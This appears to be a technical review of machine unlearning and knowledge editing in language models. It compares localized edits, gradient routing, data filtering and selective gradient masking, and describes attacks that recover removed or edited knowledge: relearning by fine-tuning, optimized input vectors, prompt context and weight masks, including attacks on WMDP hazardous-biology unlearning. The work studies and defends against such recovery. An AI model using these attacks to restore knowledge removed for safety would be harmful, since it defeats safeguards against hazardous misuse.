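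The researchers tuned the learning rate for the lookup, causal tracing and whole-model groups using only measures available during training, so the robustness tests did not influence the settings. They reused a learning rate from one of these three groups for each remaining group, which may have put some controls at a disadvantage.

### Answers in another format

All the groups did about equally well on the training prompt, but they differed when the question became multiple choice. For the edited athletes, the lookup group's rate of choosing the new, false sport was more than 40 percentage points higher than the rates of the other groups in the main comparison, including the whole-model control. When the task was to reassign all of a sport's athletes to golf, most groups performed about equally well. On CounterFact, the lookup edits carried over best to multiple choice and to paraphrases,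 and affected similar facts least.

The 40-point lead is in how often the model adopts the new answer, but how often it still gives the old one matters more for unlearning. The first version of the paper reports this for each control, using Gemma-7B for the sports tasks and Gemma-2-9B for CounterFact. The table shows how often the model still chose the original answer on multiple-choice questions.

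| Weights trained | 16 athletes edited | 16 CounterFact facts edited | All basketball players unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 10.8% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| All MLPs | 16.6% | 39.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 15.5% | 41.1% | 19.6% |
| Causal tracing | 94.5% | 48.1% | 84.9% |
| Attribution patching | 89.5% | 94.4% | 76.7% |
| Random parts | 87.5% | 65.1% | 82.2% |

The lookup group has the lowest figure in every column, but its lead over the two large controls is small. Each of the 16 athletes is worth 6.25 points, so the gaps in the first column amount to less than one athlete, and those in the second to less than two facts. The lookup edits had a clearer advantage in side effects. After the lookup edits for the athletes, the model scored 61.1% on MMLU, compared with 57.3% when training changed the whole model.

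The figures for causal tracing are high partly because many of the edits failed in the first place. In the first column's experiment, the model still gave the old sport for 59% of the edited athletes, even on the training prompt. The later version is fairer to causal tracing because every group passed that test.

The last column comes from real unlearning, which doesn't train the model to give a false answer. A model that had lost the facts should still pick basketball about a quarter of the time, so 11% is suspiciously low. The right answer was "basketball" for every athlete in the forget set, so the model may have learned to avoid that word instead of losing the facts.

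### Relearning

For the relearning attack, Guo and colleagues used Deeb and Roger's test. They retrained each model on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then asked it about the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, and about 20% after edits to the fact-lookup layers.

The first number is strong evidence that the old facts were still in the model, because the retraining data did not contain them. The held-out halves had only 8 or 32 athletes per model, but a gap of 43 points is too large for a few athletes to explain.

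The second number is harder to interpret because the edited model starts with a false answer. A model that knew neither the true sport nor a false one would guess correctly about a third of the time. If 20% is the accuracy on held-out athletes, it is below that level, which suggests that many of the false answers survived the retraining. That would show that the edit is durable, but not that the true answer is gone from the weights. A model that had never learned the athletes' sports would be a proper baseline, but Guo and colleagues note in the first version of the paper that training one would be too expensive.

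The controls are a bigger problem for the case for localization. In an appendix, Guo and colleagues report that the lookup group still resists relearning best, but they describe the whole-model, all-MLP, random and random-MLP groups as "competitive". The random groups used no information about where the facts were, so the 63% figure is better evidence that causal tracing chose a bad place to edit than that the lookup layers are an especially good one. The random groups may have resisted relearning because they happened to include some lookup weights, but if a random selection is enough, searching for those weights adds little resistance.

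An extraction attack gave a similar result. The researchers optimized a short sequence of input vectors to make the edited models name the true sports of half the athletes, then tested it on the other half. On Gemma-2-9B, the attack recovered over 60% accuracy for edits guided by output effects, but less than 40% for lookup, all-MLP and whole-model edits. Averaged across the three models, it did not raise accuracy much above chance for any type of edit.

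The first version reported a clearer advantage for lookup edits. Guo and colleagues retrained models on two of the 16 edited athletes, and accuracy on all 16 recovered significantly in every group except the lookup group. They also tested unlearning the sports without teaching false ones. After retraining, the lookup and whole-model groups both stayed near the 33% expected from guessing, while every other group, including all MLPs, answered correctly for the full set. But the whole-model group's accuracy on the athletes it should have remembered was 57%, compared with 97.5% for the lookup group. In this second test, lookup edits did less damage to other knowledge than whole-model training, but the forgetting was no harder to reverse.

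### One informative task

The relearning comparison in the later version depends on a single task. When the edit had changed the answer for every athlete in a sport to golf, retraining on half the athletes restored 100% accuracy in every group. This result is not evidence about storage, because a model can infer from the first half that the answer for the rest is also basketball.

On CounterFact, by contrast, no group recovered more than 7%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the attack was too weak for these facts. That may be right, but the hypothesis predicts that edits to the extraction stage are easy to reverse, and here they were not. CounterFact covers many kinds of facts, so the edited facts may share fewer mechanisms in the model than the facts about athletes do, and relearning one would do little to restore the others. In that case, the finding about athletes may apply only to sets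 of very similar facts.

### Choosing the lookup layers

Guo and colleagues chose the lookup layers partly by hand, using their probe results for sports and their path patching results for CounterFact. For CounterFact, they kept every MLP layer with an effect above 0.02, measured on the same facts they then edited. In the first version, this gave layers 3–5, 7–10 and 14–17 of Gemma-2-9B. A developer would need to repeat the analysis for new kinds of facts, and another researcher might draw the boundaries differently.

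They also tested which weights matter when training is free to choose. They trained masks that switch off about 6 million weights and counted where those weights were:

| Weights the mask could use | Extraction heads switched off | Extraction MLPs switched off | Lookup MLPs switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 1.3% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| All MLPs | – | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| Causal tracing | 0.11% | 0.15% | 0.13% |

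They take these results as evidence that untargeted edits and output tracing mainly change the extraction stage. The extraction heads stand out in the whole-model row, but the shares for the two groups of MLPs are nearly equal, and with all MLPs available, the mask switched off slightly more of the lookup weights. Untargeted training seems to change both stages, which could explain why the whole-model control resisted relearning so well.

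### Traces of the old fact

Guo and colleagues looked for the old facts inside the edited models by training probes on athletes whose facts they had not edited, then applying the probes to athletes whose facts they had. After edits guided by output tracing, the probes identified the old sport almost perfectly at some early layers. After lookup edits, the probes were worst at identifying the old sport, and they detected the new sport at earlier layers than after any other kind of edit.

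Much of this difference would appear even if both kinds of edit left the same amount of knowledge in the weights. An edit at layer 20 cannot change the residual stream at layer 10, so a probe there will still find the old sport, whereas an edit at layers 2 to 7 changes the stream from those layers on. The probe results confirm that the lookup edits changed what enters the stream, as hypothesized, but they don't show whether the old association is still in the weights. In Gemma-2-9B, the whole-model, all-MLP and random-MLP controls were also competitive on this test.

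An edit at a well-localized site can also leave a trace that a probe detects. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), causal tracing attributed a four-layer transformer's recall of a memorized sentence to a single attention head. After an edit confined to that head, a probe for the memorized text still scored a perfect 1.000. MEMIT cut the probability of recall from 0.978 to less than 0.0001 and also left the probe's score at 1.000. These tests involved memorized text in small models, so they don't contradict the findings on athletes, but they show that a model can become very unlikely to produce text that a probe still detects in its internal state.

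### Later attention can bring an edited fact back

If changing the lookup layers stops a fact from entering the residual stream, later layers should have nothing to retrieve. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied cases where the old answer returned after an edit, which they call superficial editing. For example, an edited model says that IBM created Internet Explorer 10, but goes back to saying Microsoft if the prompt first asks whether Microsoft created it.

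The researchers tested seven editing methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models. Before each prompt, they placed an encyclopedia summary of the old answer, repetitions of that answer, or a question that contained it. On Llama's CounterFact cases, after ROME edits, the old answer returned in 55% of cases with the summary, 62% with the repetitions and 38% with the question. With AlphaEdit, a newer method, the summary brought it back in 73% of cases. These percentages are a poor guide to how often edits fail in general, because the researchers kept only cases where an attack had already worked against ROME, MEMIT or MEND.

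Xie and colleagues then traced where the old answer came from. At the last token of the subject's name, the new answer ranked above the old one throughout the early layers, even when the attack succeeded, so the edit had changed the lookup stage there. The old answer appeared at the end of the prompt, where certain attention heads in later layers added it. These heads account for part of the effect: switching off the most active of them in the ROME-edited Llama model lowered the old answer's probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%.

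They conclude that these heads encode the original knowledge. A simpler possibility is that the heads copy the old answer from the prompt, since every added text names or describes it. A model that had never learned who employs Tim Cook might also answer "Apple" after reading the word ten times. Researchers would need to give such a model the same prompts to tell which explanation is right.

Xie and colleagues also split each head's output matrix into separate directions and found that a few of them, combined, often pointed to the old answer and rarely to the new one. But they chose the directions that most increased the old answer's probability, which biased the comparison towards it. A head that copies words from the prompt would also need directions for writing them. The study is good evidence that late attention can restore an edited answer, but weak evidence that the fact is stored there.

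In a small extension to unlearning, the researchers used gradient ascent to remove knowledge from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and collected 50 cases where an optimized suffix brought the right answer back. Removing the most important 10% of directions in selected heads lowered the probability of the right answer from 54% to 29%. They suggest countering superficial editing by modifying late attention layers, nearly the opposite of what Guo and colleagues recommend. Such a change could block this way of recovering the fact while leaving other ways open.

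Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, avoid the copying problem by attacking the weights and adding nothing to the prompt. They trained a single mask to reverse many ROME edits by setting the same small share of the edited layer's weights to zero, then applied it to edits of other facts. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing 10% of the layer's weights made the model prefer the old answer again for 82% of these unseen edits. Across three models and two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, the masks reversed 68–82% of unseen edits.

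The same mask worked for different facts, so the old answers must still have been in the model and could not have come from the mask. Holmov and colleagues found that the edited layer writes an unusually strong signal into the residual stream. Later attention layers then focus on that signal instead of the old fact. Applying the mask before editing reduced the success rate of new edits from 98% to 38%, so the edits seem to depend on this mechanism.

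An edit to an MLP layer in the lookup region can therefore suppress a fact without removing it. Guo and colleagues' finding may still hold, because ROME changes one matrix in one layer, while they trained six or more MLP layers together. Their edits may last longer because they cover more of the places that supply the fact. Training a shared mask on their edited models would test whether the edits removed the facts. If they did, the mask should fail to bring back facts it wasn't trained on.

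Even a good result on that test would be far from showing that the method can remove hazardous knowledge. Guo and colleagues present their method as a way to remove harmful knowledge and private information, but their main experiments train the model to give a specific false answer to questions whose true answer is short and known. A developer who wants to remove virology knowledge has no such replacement answer to train towards, and a probe that chooses among three sports cannot locate the layers that look up virology facts.

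## If the storage site is known exactly, does targeting it help?

Guo and colleagues had to estimate which layers look facts up. If an edit to such layers fails, the estimate may have been wrong, or changing the right weights may not help much. Researchers can separate these explanations by training new facts into chosen weights while freezing the rest. If unlearning then fails, poor localization can't be the reason.

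Two teams have tried this. Their results appear to conflict, but they measured different outcomes, and each left out a test that the other ran. One found that unlearning worked no better in the weights that held the facts than in other weights. The other found that a method that used the facts' known location did less damage to the model and made some facts harder to recover.

### The right weights against random ones

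In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct on 90% of TOFU's fictitious authors. (A different team developed the distillation method UNDO.) They then picked a random 10% of the value vectors in each model's MLP layers, froze everything else and trained the facts about the remaining 10% of authors into those vectors.

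They unlearned these facts in two runs. The oracle run changed only the vectors that held the facts, while the random run changed only another 10% of the vectors, which had not been used to learn them. Both runs used the same loss and changed the same number of weights, so they differed only in which vectors they changed.

Longer or stronger unlearning usually brings more forgetting and more damage, so a comparison at one stopping point can mislead. The researchers therefore compared whole curves, using a measure of how much help a model needs to complete an answer:

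extraction strength = 1 − (answer tokens the model must be given / all answer tokens)

Extraction strength is 0.75 if a model can finish a 20-token answer exactly after seeing its first five tokens. Good unlearning lowers this number for the forget set and keeps it high for the retain set. The researchers blended the original and unlearned weights in different proportions, plotted forgetting against retention, and measured the area under the curve, which is larger when the balance between the two is better.

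| Unlearning loss | Llama, random | Llama, oracle | OLMo, random | OLMo, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

No pair of averages differs by more than 0.007, which is less than the typical variation between random seeds. Lee and colleagues also compared TOFU's forget quality when a model had lost 5% of its utility. Every p-value was above 0.3 across both measures, all four losses and both models. A large advantage for the oracle would have been visible, but each average covers only five seeds, so the results don't prove that the two locations are equally good.

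A smaller test with invented phone numbers and email addresses gave a similar result. The area was 0.482 for the oracle run and 0.473 for the random run (p = 0.44).

The forget quality scores also show that even the oracle runs left models that were easy to tell apart from one that had never learned the facts. Forget quality is a p-value, and the reported scores average between about −8.6 and −14.3, so they must be logarithms. Whatever the base, these p-values are far below 0.05. This is a weakness in the experiment, because it compares two mediocre results, and a loss that forgets more thoroughly might gain more from the right location.

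### Cancelling a fact without erasing it

Knowing where the planted vectors are might not help when training uses a loss on the model's output, because that loss doesn't specify what the vectors should become. To address this, Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with more direct supervision, training each MLP layer to reproduce the output it had before the model learned the forget set. Changing random vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the vectors that held the facts.

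The key-value picture of MLP layers explains how this can happen. Suppose that learning a fact added a vector d to one value vector, and that this vector's coefficient is 0.5 when the model reads the question. The fact then contributes 0.5d to the layer's output. If another value vector has a coefficient of 0.25 on the same question, subtracting 2d from it cancels the contribution:

0.5 × d − 0.25 × 2d = 0

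The layer now behaves as if it had never learned the fact, but d is still in the weights. A single vector could not cancel many facts this way, because the coefficients vary by question. The random run could adjust over a thousand vectors per layer, which gave it much more freedom.

Neither extraction strength nor forget quality can distinguish cancelling knowledge from erasing it. A relearning test might, but Lee and colleagues don't report one. Their results are good evidence that many sets of weights can produce the same forgetting, but they don't show that the forgetting would be equally durable.

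### Existing localization methods against chance

The same team tested three ways of choosing which value vectors to change. Activations picks the vectors that contribute most strongly to the layer's output, MemFlex compares gradients on the forget and retain sets, and WAGLE estimates how much each weight contributes to forgetting and interferes with retention. This time the team trained all the facts into the model in the ordinary way, then applied NPO to the top 10% of vectors under each method.

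| Vectors changed | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

Random choice had the largest area in both models. In three follow-up tests on Llama, WAGLE had a larger area than random choice twice, by 0.005 each time, but worse forget quality in all three.

One possible reason is that these methods select vectors with a strong influence on the output, including on questions the model should still answer. The researchers adjusted the learning rate until each run had forgotten nearly everything, and the rate for random vectors was six times the rate for those chosen by Activations or WAGLE. This suggests that small changes to the selected vectors had large effects, whether or not those vectors stored the facts.

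The comparison may not be entirely fair to MemFlex and WAGLE, which normally select units other than value vectors. But one follow-up used WAGLE's original procedure, which scores individual weights, and WAGLE still didn't beat a random choice.

### Planting personal data in known weights

Boglioni and colleagues built their testbed, LACUNA, from OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights. They continued the models' training on 4.3 billion tokens of general text, mixed with documents and questions about 1,200 fictional people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while general text could change the whole model.

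The eligible weights included attention and MLP layers but not the last two blocks, the input embeddings or the normalization weights. Neither model memorized the data well enough when a group had only 1% or 2% of the weights. After planting the data, the researchers briefly fine-tuned only the last two blocks to teach the models to answer questions about people.

Three groups supply the forget set and three supply the retain set, so the data to remove is stored in a known 15% of the eligible weights. The researchers tested email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers separately, with 100 people to forget in each test.

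The comparison covers four methods. SimNPO is untargeted, AlphaEdit edits the down-projections of layers 4 to 8, and MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to change. The fourth, OracleGrad, is given the true storage locations and applies gradient difference only there.

To score how well each method targeted the planted data, the researchers calculated

AUC = probability that a random weight inside the mask scores higher than a random weight outside it

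Here the mask is the set of weights that hold the forget data. The simplest score is the size of a weight's change. Suppose a method changes three weights inside the mask by 5, 3 and 1, and two outside it by 2 and 0. Pairing each weight inside the mask with each one outside gives six pairs. The inside weight changed more in five of them, so the AUC is 0.83. Chance would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect targeting would give 1. The researchers also tried scores that measure whether unlearning reversed the changes made during planting, and they used each method's best result.

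The table shows the results for email addresses. Exact memorization is the share of answer tokens that the model still predicts correctly.

| Model | Method | Exact memorization of forget set | Change in MMLU, points | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | AlphaEdit | 63.2% | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| | MemFlex | 36.8% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| | SimNPO | 17.7% | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| | OracleGrad | 1.6% | −1.2 | 0.915 |
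| 7B | AlphaEdit | 37.1% | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| | MemFlex | 1.6% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| | SimNPO | 9.8% | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| | OracleGrad | 1.6% | −1.5 | 0.911 |

OracleGrad's AUC is high by design, because the method cannot change weights outside the mask. The AUC is probably below 1 because some weights inside the mask didn't change either. If ties count as half, an AUC of 0.915 means that 83% of the weights in the mask changed (0.83 + 0.17 / 2 = 0.915).

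AUC measures how selective the weight changes are, not how much of the planted data they erased. An AUC near 0.5 therefore does not mean that SimNPO missed the data. A method that changes every weight by a similar amount also scores 0.5, although it changes all the weights that hold the facts.

SimNPO lowered the 7B model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points for every kind of data, while OracleGrad lowered it by at most 1.5. SimNPO doesn't always do this much damage, since Qian and colleagues lost far less general ability when they used it on Zephyr-7B. The settings that Boglioni and colleagues chose for the 7B model may have been too aggressive, which would exaggerate the benefit of knowing where the knowledge is stored.

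### Does the planted data come back?

The retraining attack in LACUNA uses none of the forgotten data. Boglioni and colleagues repeated the question-answering fine-tuning on other people the model had memorized, none of whom were in the forget set or the retain set. They then prompted the model 200 times and counted how many of the 100 forgotten people had their data leaked at least once.

For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked the data of many people, SimNPO leaked less, and OracleGrad leaked least. But for phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO and OracleGrad were equally resistant. On licences, they leaked the data of exactly the same people, so some items may be hard to unlearn with either method.

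The comparison between MemFlex and OracleGrad on the 7B model gives some evidence that targeting helps. Before the attack, both had reduced exact memorization of email addresses to 1.6%, with the same drop in MMLU. MemFlex was much easier to reverse, although it leaked no phone numbers. MemFlex's settings combine a negative weight on the forget loss with a positive weight on the retain loss, which resembles gradient difference, so it is a fairer comparison than SimNPO. However, it ran for 20 passes through the data instead of 200 and chose its weights differently.

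Guessing may explain part of the email result. An email address can often be guessed from a person's name, and the attack allows 200 attempts. If a model that had never seen a person guessed their address correctly 1% of the time on each attempt, it would succeed at least once in 87% of cases (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). At 0.1%, it would succeed in 18% of cases. A proper baseline would apply the same attack to a model that never trained on these people. Phone and licence numbers are nearly impossible to guess, and OracleGrad and SimNPO tied on those fields.

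The attack also fine-tunes only the last two blocks, which are outside the mask, so it cannot undo any of OracleGrad's changes. SimNPO is untargeted, so it could have put some of its suppression in those two blocks, where the attack can reverse it directly. Retraining the whole model, which an attacker with the published weights could do, would be a fairer test of both methods.

### The missing control

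The two studies are compatible, because they have different gaps:

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights holding the forget data | 10% of MLP value vectors | 15% of eligible attention and MLP weights |
| Main comparison | Same loss, different location | Different loss and location |
| Random weights of equal number | Yes | No |
| Retraining attack | No | Yes, on the last two blocks |
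| Advantage for the true location | None found | Clearest for email addresses |

Targeting the known storage site might make the facts harder to recover even if it doesn't change how the model answers after unlearning. LACUNA can't establish this, because OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its loss, the number of weights it changes and the location of those weights. Any of these differences could explain why OracleGrad leaked less.

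The obvious control is gradient difference on a random mask of the same size. LACUNA reports no such run in its main results or appendix. It would be easy to set up, because the six groups occupy 30% of the eligible weights and leave 70% to draw from. Researchers could pick a random 15% from those, apply the same loss until forgetting and general ability match OracleGrad's, and then retrain both models in full.

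If the random mask resisted retraining as well as the true one, the advantage would come from the loss or from changing fewer weights. If retraining recovered much more with the random mask, the location would matter. Lee and colleagues found that the two masks look alike before any attack, so a gap after retraining would be good evidence that the random mask had only cancelled the data, not removed it. A third run that applied gradient difference to all the weights would show whether narrow targeting works better than changing them all.

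In Deeb and Roger's birthday experiments, retraining brought back most of the birthdays when unlearning had missed the layers that held them, but not when gradient difference could change the whole model. Missing the storage site therefore seems to make forgetting easy to reverse, at least for facts that the experimenters added themselves. But unlearning across the whole model also covers the storage site, so the experiments support including that site in the update without showing that the update should be limited to it.

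Planted data may also be stored differently from ordinary knowledge. Boglioni and colleagues confine each group's data to randomly chosen individual weights, and they acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories in such confined places. Lee and colleagues likewise say it is unclear whether their findings apply to models that learned the facts with all their weights. Overlap with other knowledge could matter too. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares models on the same data and finds that three unlearning algorithms all do better when the forget and retain knowledge share less structure.

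### Training knowledge into weights that can be deleted

In these experiments, the weights that store the planted facts are also used for other things, so a developer can't just delete them. The developer could instead prepare for removal during the original training, by keeping the unwanted knowledge in its own weights and making the rest of the model work without them.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a general way to do this. Normally, each training text can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies some of the gradients by a mask that depends on the text:

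routed gradient = mask × ordinary gradient

A mask of 0 blocks the update and a mask of 1 leaves it unchanged. The mask affects only which weights are updated, not how the model computes its predictions.

One method for removing knowledge adds extra neurons to certain layers, then trains the model from scratch while steering what it learns from the unwanted text into those neurons. It then deletes the neurons and briefly fine-tunes the model on acceptable text to repair the damage.

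The experiment used a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about a fifth of the data. The experiment compared the method with RMU and with data filtering, which trains a new model without the labelled stories. The attack retrained each model on 64 stories from the forget set.

When every forget story was labelled, filtering resisted retraining best. Gradient routing matched RMU after the researchers corrected for its greater damage to the model, and combining the two worked better than either alone. When some forget stories were unlabelled, gradient routing beat filtering both before and after retraining. However, it made the model worse on the stories it was meant to keep, and this damage grew with the amount of text routed.

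Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned about forests from labelled stories, they also help to predict unlabelled ones. The rest of the model then makes smaller errors on those stories, so it learns less about forests from them. An alternative design with separate MLPs for forget and retain text lacked this advantage, because its forget MLP never processed the unlabelled stories.

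They also tried a model with 0.7 billion weights, routing 20 virology-related tokens such as "virus" and "vaccine" to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons did severe damage at first, raising the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on virology papers (by 1.69).

After a short repair and retraining on two virology papers, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above on web text. This means the typical probability of the right token was about 17% lower on virology and 3% lower on web text. The difference is real but modest, and retraining on two papers is a very weak attack.

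### A model that never saw the data

Filtering is a useful benchmark for these methods because a model trained on filtered data has no hidden knowledge to recover. If it learns the material during an attack, that knowledge must have come from the attack itself. A removal method doesn't need to resist attacks better than such a model does.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering hazardous biology out of pretraining data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list drawn from the WMDP forget set. One version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the other, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training,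 and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as the best existing post-training defences withstood. Filtering achieves this without any theory of where a model would have stored the knowledge, which sets a high standard for targeted methods that aim to be durable.

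Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, compared an improved form of gradient routing with this kind of baseline. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in every block for the forget data. It treats training text in three ways:

| Text | How the model trains on it |
|---|---|
| Labelled as forget data | Only the reserved weights change |
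| Labelled as safe | The reserved weights are switched off |
| Unlabelled | All weights work and change as usual |

When the reserved weights are turned off during training on safe text, the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The main test used a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, with biology articles as the forget data. The researchers then retrained the whole model on a mixture of biology and other articles, and measured how long it took to predict biology articles as well as a normally trained model did.

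| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. Masking therefore forced the attacker to use about two thirds as much biology text as the original training set contained, compared with a tenth for RMU. The comparison includes only one unlearning method, RMU, in a single configuration, so stronger methods such as sharpness-aware NPO might narrow the gap.

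A damaged model may also relearn slowly because it is worse at everything. Shilov and colleagues checked this by stopping the filtered models' training early, when they predicted general text about as badly as the masked model. The masked model still took about as long to relearn biology as the model with only biology filtered out, so general damage doesn't explain its resistance. The masked model's loss fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the biology was easier to recover than the rest.

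The researchers also tried leaving parts of the model outside the mask. One version let biology text change the MLP down-projections and the attention output matrices throughout the model. Another left all the attention weights open as well and protected only the first MLP matrix. Both versions gave a worse balance between forgetting and retention than either full masking or filtering. Knowledge apparently spreads into whatever weights training leaves open, including some outside the first MLP matrix, so the usual view that facts belong in MLP layers is not a reliable guide to confining it.

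### Missed labels, cost and scale

Masking's advantage over filtering is clearest when labels are incomplete. In a smaller test, the researchers trained a model on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove the Spanish, 20% of which they had left unlabelled (about 144 million tokens). After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. Less than 1% of the unlabelled text therefore had a lasting effect, whereas all of it would have with filtering. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

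Incomplete labels are a realistic problem. Shilov and colleagues point out that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous biology documents only at a setting where most documents it flags are harmless.

The drawback is less efficient training. On general knowledge, the masked Wikipedia model did as well as an ordinary model trained with 5% less computation. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, it did as well as one trained with 38% less. The equivalent reduction for those subjects was 7% after filtering out biology alone and 67% after filtering out the related subjects too.

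A developer might also want to give trusted users the complete model and everyone else a version with the reserved weights deleted. This works badly with the default settings, because the complete model learns biology only as well as if it had been trained with 85% less compute. Looser masking lowers that figure to 30% but makes the later removal somewhat less thorough.

In a later paper, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small MLP module to each layer for every restricted subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Text on a restricted subject always updates that subject's modules but only sometimes updates the shared weights. Switching off those modules removes the model's knowledge of the subject, so one training run can serve users with different permissions.

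In a model with 800 million weights, removal resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did and substantially better than unlearning after training. The fine-tuning used only about half a million tokens, far fewer than in the Wikipedia test. But removal's results stayed close to those of filtering across models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, which makes it less likely that the earlier results were specific to tiny models.

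Many current models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many MLPs, called experts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving these models' hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can remove.

There is still less evidence on hazardous knowledge than on harmless substitutes. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for WMDP and measured only how well the models predicted text, which may not reflect what a user could do with the answers. Removing knowledge from the weights also doesn't stop a model from using it when someone supplies it in a prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered models. None of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

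Gradient masking also has to be applied during the original training, so it cannot help a developer whose model already has the knowledge spread through its weights. That developer has to rely on unlearning, and even when the storage site is known exactly, targeting it has not yet been shown to make unlearning more durable than applying the same loss to randomly chosen weights.

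## Do targeted methods hold up when hazardous knowledge is attacked?

Planting facts lets researchers control where a model stores them, but nobody has located the hazardous knowledge that developers want to remove. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to make its removal last by targeting particular attention heads, layers or directions. Their designers tested them with relearning attacks on WMDP, and the methods that target directions have held up best so far.

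A low score after an attack doesn't show that the choice of location helped, because each method also changes the loss, trains against simulated attacks or puts tighter limits on damage to the model. To isolate the effect of location, researchers have to substitute other heads, layers or directions and keep everything else the same.

### Choosing attention heads

Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, look for the attention heads most involved in processing hazardous text. Their method is called ALMPU. They freeze the model's weights and give each head a vector of adjustable factors, A:

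adjusted output = (1 + A) × head output

Training on hazardous text moves the heads' scaling factors away from zero wherever rescaling helps the model predict that text. The heads with the largest factors count as the most sensitive, and in Zephyr-7B they are concentrated in layers 5 to 9. The factors measure influence on the output, which doesn't distinguish heads that store knowledge from heads that pass it on.

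Training then alternates between two steps. One changes the model's weights using RMU's loss. The other keeps the weights fixed and trains small vectors, added to the outputs of the selected heads, to restore the original model's predictions on hazardous text. These vectors simulate an attack at the selected heads, and the aim is for the model to keep the knowledge suppressed despite it.

In the real attack, Tian and Zhou fine-tuned each model on a few examples from the biology forget set. The table shows accuracy on WMDP biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.6%.

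| Examples used in the attack | NPO | RMU | ALMPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 29.1% | 29.9% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 48.4% | 33.3% |
| 20 | 60.0% | 61.8% | 45.4% |
| 50 | 64.0% | 63.9% | 57.8% |

ALMPU resists ten examples well, but 50 examples bring back 80% of the lost accuracy.

Tian and Zhou also ran the comparison that isolates the choice of heads. They kept the loss and the simulated attack but applied the attack to other heads:

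| Heads in the simulated attack | No attack | 25 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected heads | 29.9% | 46.6% | 57.8% |
| Random 25% | 30.8% | 54.9% | 61.8% |
| Random 75% | 35.7% | 47.8% | 59.7% |
| All heads | 36.1% | 45.2% | 56.9% |

The selected heads did better than random ones. But using all the heads, which requires no localization, gave slightly lower accuracy after both attacks, though it produced weaker forgetting before them. Most of ALMPU's advantage over RMU after 50 examples therefore seems to come from training against an attack. Selecting heads mainly helps the model forget more before an attack.

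Training against attacks can also work much better than this without any localization. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds such training to NPO and tests it on the same model and benchmark. After fine-tuning on 60 examples, biology accuracy was 36%, versus 63% for plain NPO. Plain NPO scored 64% after 50 examples in Tian and Zhou's test, so the two attacks were probably about equally strong. The comparison with ALMPU is rough, because Tian and Zhou don't report how much their method reduces general ability.

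### Layers that hide what other layers know

*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (Guo, Wen and colleagues) selects groups of layers to target. It argues that ordinary unlearning mostly changes a few "cover layers", which suppress knowledge that other layers still hold. For example, if layer 10 supplies a hazardous fact and layer 25 has learned to suppress it, layer 25 may also block most of the training signal that would have changed layer 10.

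Their method, KUnBR, tries to get around the cover layers in three steps:

1. Unlearn with gradient difference, updating all the weights.
2. Score each layer by the total size of its gradients on the forget set, group neighbouring layers into blocks and select the blocks with the highest scores.
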